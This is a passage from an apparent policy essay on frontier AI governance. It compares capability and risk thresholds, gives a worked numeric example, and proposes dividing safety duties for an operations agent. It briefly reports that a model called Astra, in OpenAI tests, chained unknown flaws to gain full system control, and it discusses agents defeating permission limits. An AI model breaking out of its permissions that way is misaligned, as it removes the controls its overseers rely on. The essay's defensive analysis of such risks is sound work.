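Someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to be triggers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which directly state how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may increase the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. It therefore combines likelihood and severity, the two factors that capability triggers seemed to leave out.

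An invented example shows how a developer could get from one kind of threshold to the other:

1. The developer decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion.
2. Experts estimate that 20 criminal groups would each use the model for one attempt a year.
3. Each attempt may then have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success because of the model.
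4. Experts choose the test result at which they think a model would exceed that chance. This becomes the capability threshold.

If 200 groups tried, each attempt could have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, so the threshold would have to be stricter. The tests would look equally objective in both cases. A developer who skipped the first three steps and picked a test result directly would still be making the same estimates, but without writing them down.

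Thresholds for severity also vary widely. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. The two factors are considered again after the trigger, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold for that judgment.

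Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but consider current risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

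This is a good answer to the charge that triggers only hide the matrix. A few specialists make the estimates once, in advance, and others can criticise them, so the 1,000 firms don't each have to guess how many criminal groups exist. The estimates also refer to a defined disaster instead of a vague band such as "high". The disadvantage is that if the experts in step 2 are wrong by a factor of ten, the error affects every customer of every developer that copied the threshold.

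### Splitting the duties

Triggers and limits on permissions have largely different gaps, which is the main reason to combine them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), divides responsibility for an agent among the model's developer, the company that deploys the system and the user. Its suggested practices include restricting what an agent can do and requiring approval for some actions. Under its own framework, OpenAI also accepts restricted permissions as a safeguard against a misaligned model. Nagaraj and Lee's analysis also supports such restrictions where harm would be irreversible, because in their model only prevention reduces that harm.

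For the operations agent, the duties could look like this:

| Who acts | When the duty applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model crosses a capability threshold | Monitoring of all agents that use tools, limited access to dangerous abilities, and a notice to customers |
| Company running the agent | The agent can change data, whatever its model | One backup out of the agent's reach, no unneeded permissions, and a limit on actions per day |
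| Company running the agent | An action cannot be undone | Approval by an engineer who checks the facts independently |
| Both | The model reaches a new level in cybersecurity | A fresh test of whether the agent's permissions still hold |

The third duty may be less work than it appears. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. If the same share of the operations agent's consequential actions were irreversible, an engineer would have to review about 100 a year, or two a week. That would leave time to check that a backup exists, which approving 50 actions a day does not.

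The last duty is easy to overlook. Software enforces permissions, and a sufficiently capable model may be able to break them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account complete control. The tests allowed more access to Astra's hacking abilities than ordinary customers get, and OpenAI trains and monitors the model to prevent such attacks. Even so, if the operations agent ran on a model that capable, the company could no longer assume that a backup on the same server under a different account was out of the agent's reach. It would need a copy on disconnected storage or with a separate provider.

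The notice to customers in the first row matters because a company can list its agent's passwords but cannot easily find out whether the latest update has made the model much better at getting around them. The developer knows the test results but not where each customer keeps its backups. Today a customer has to find the results in a long system card and work out what they mean for its own servers. A short notice with each update could state which thresholds the new model has crossed and which kinds of barrier it defeated in tests.
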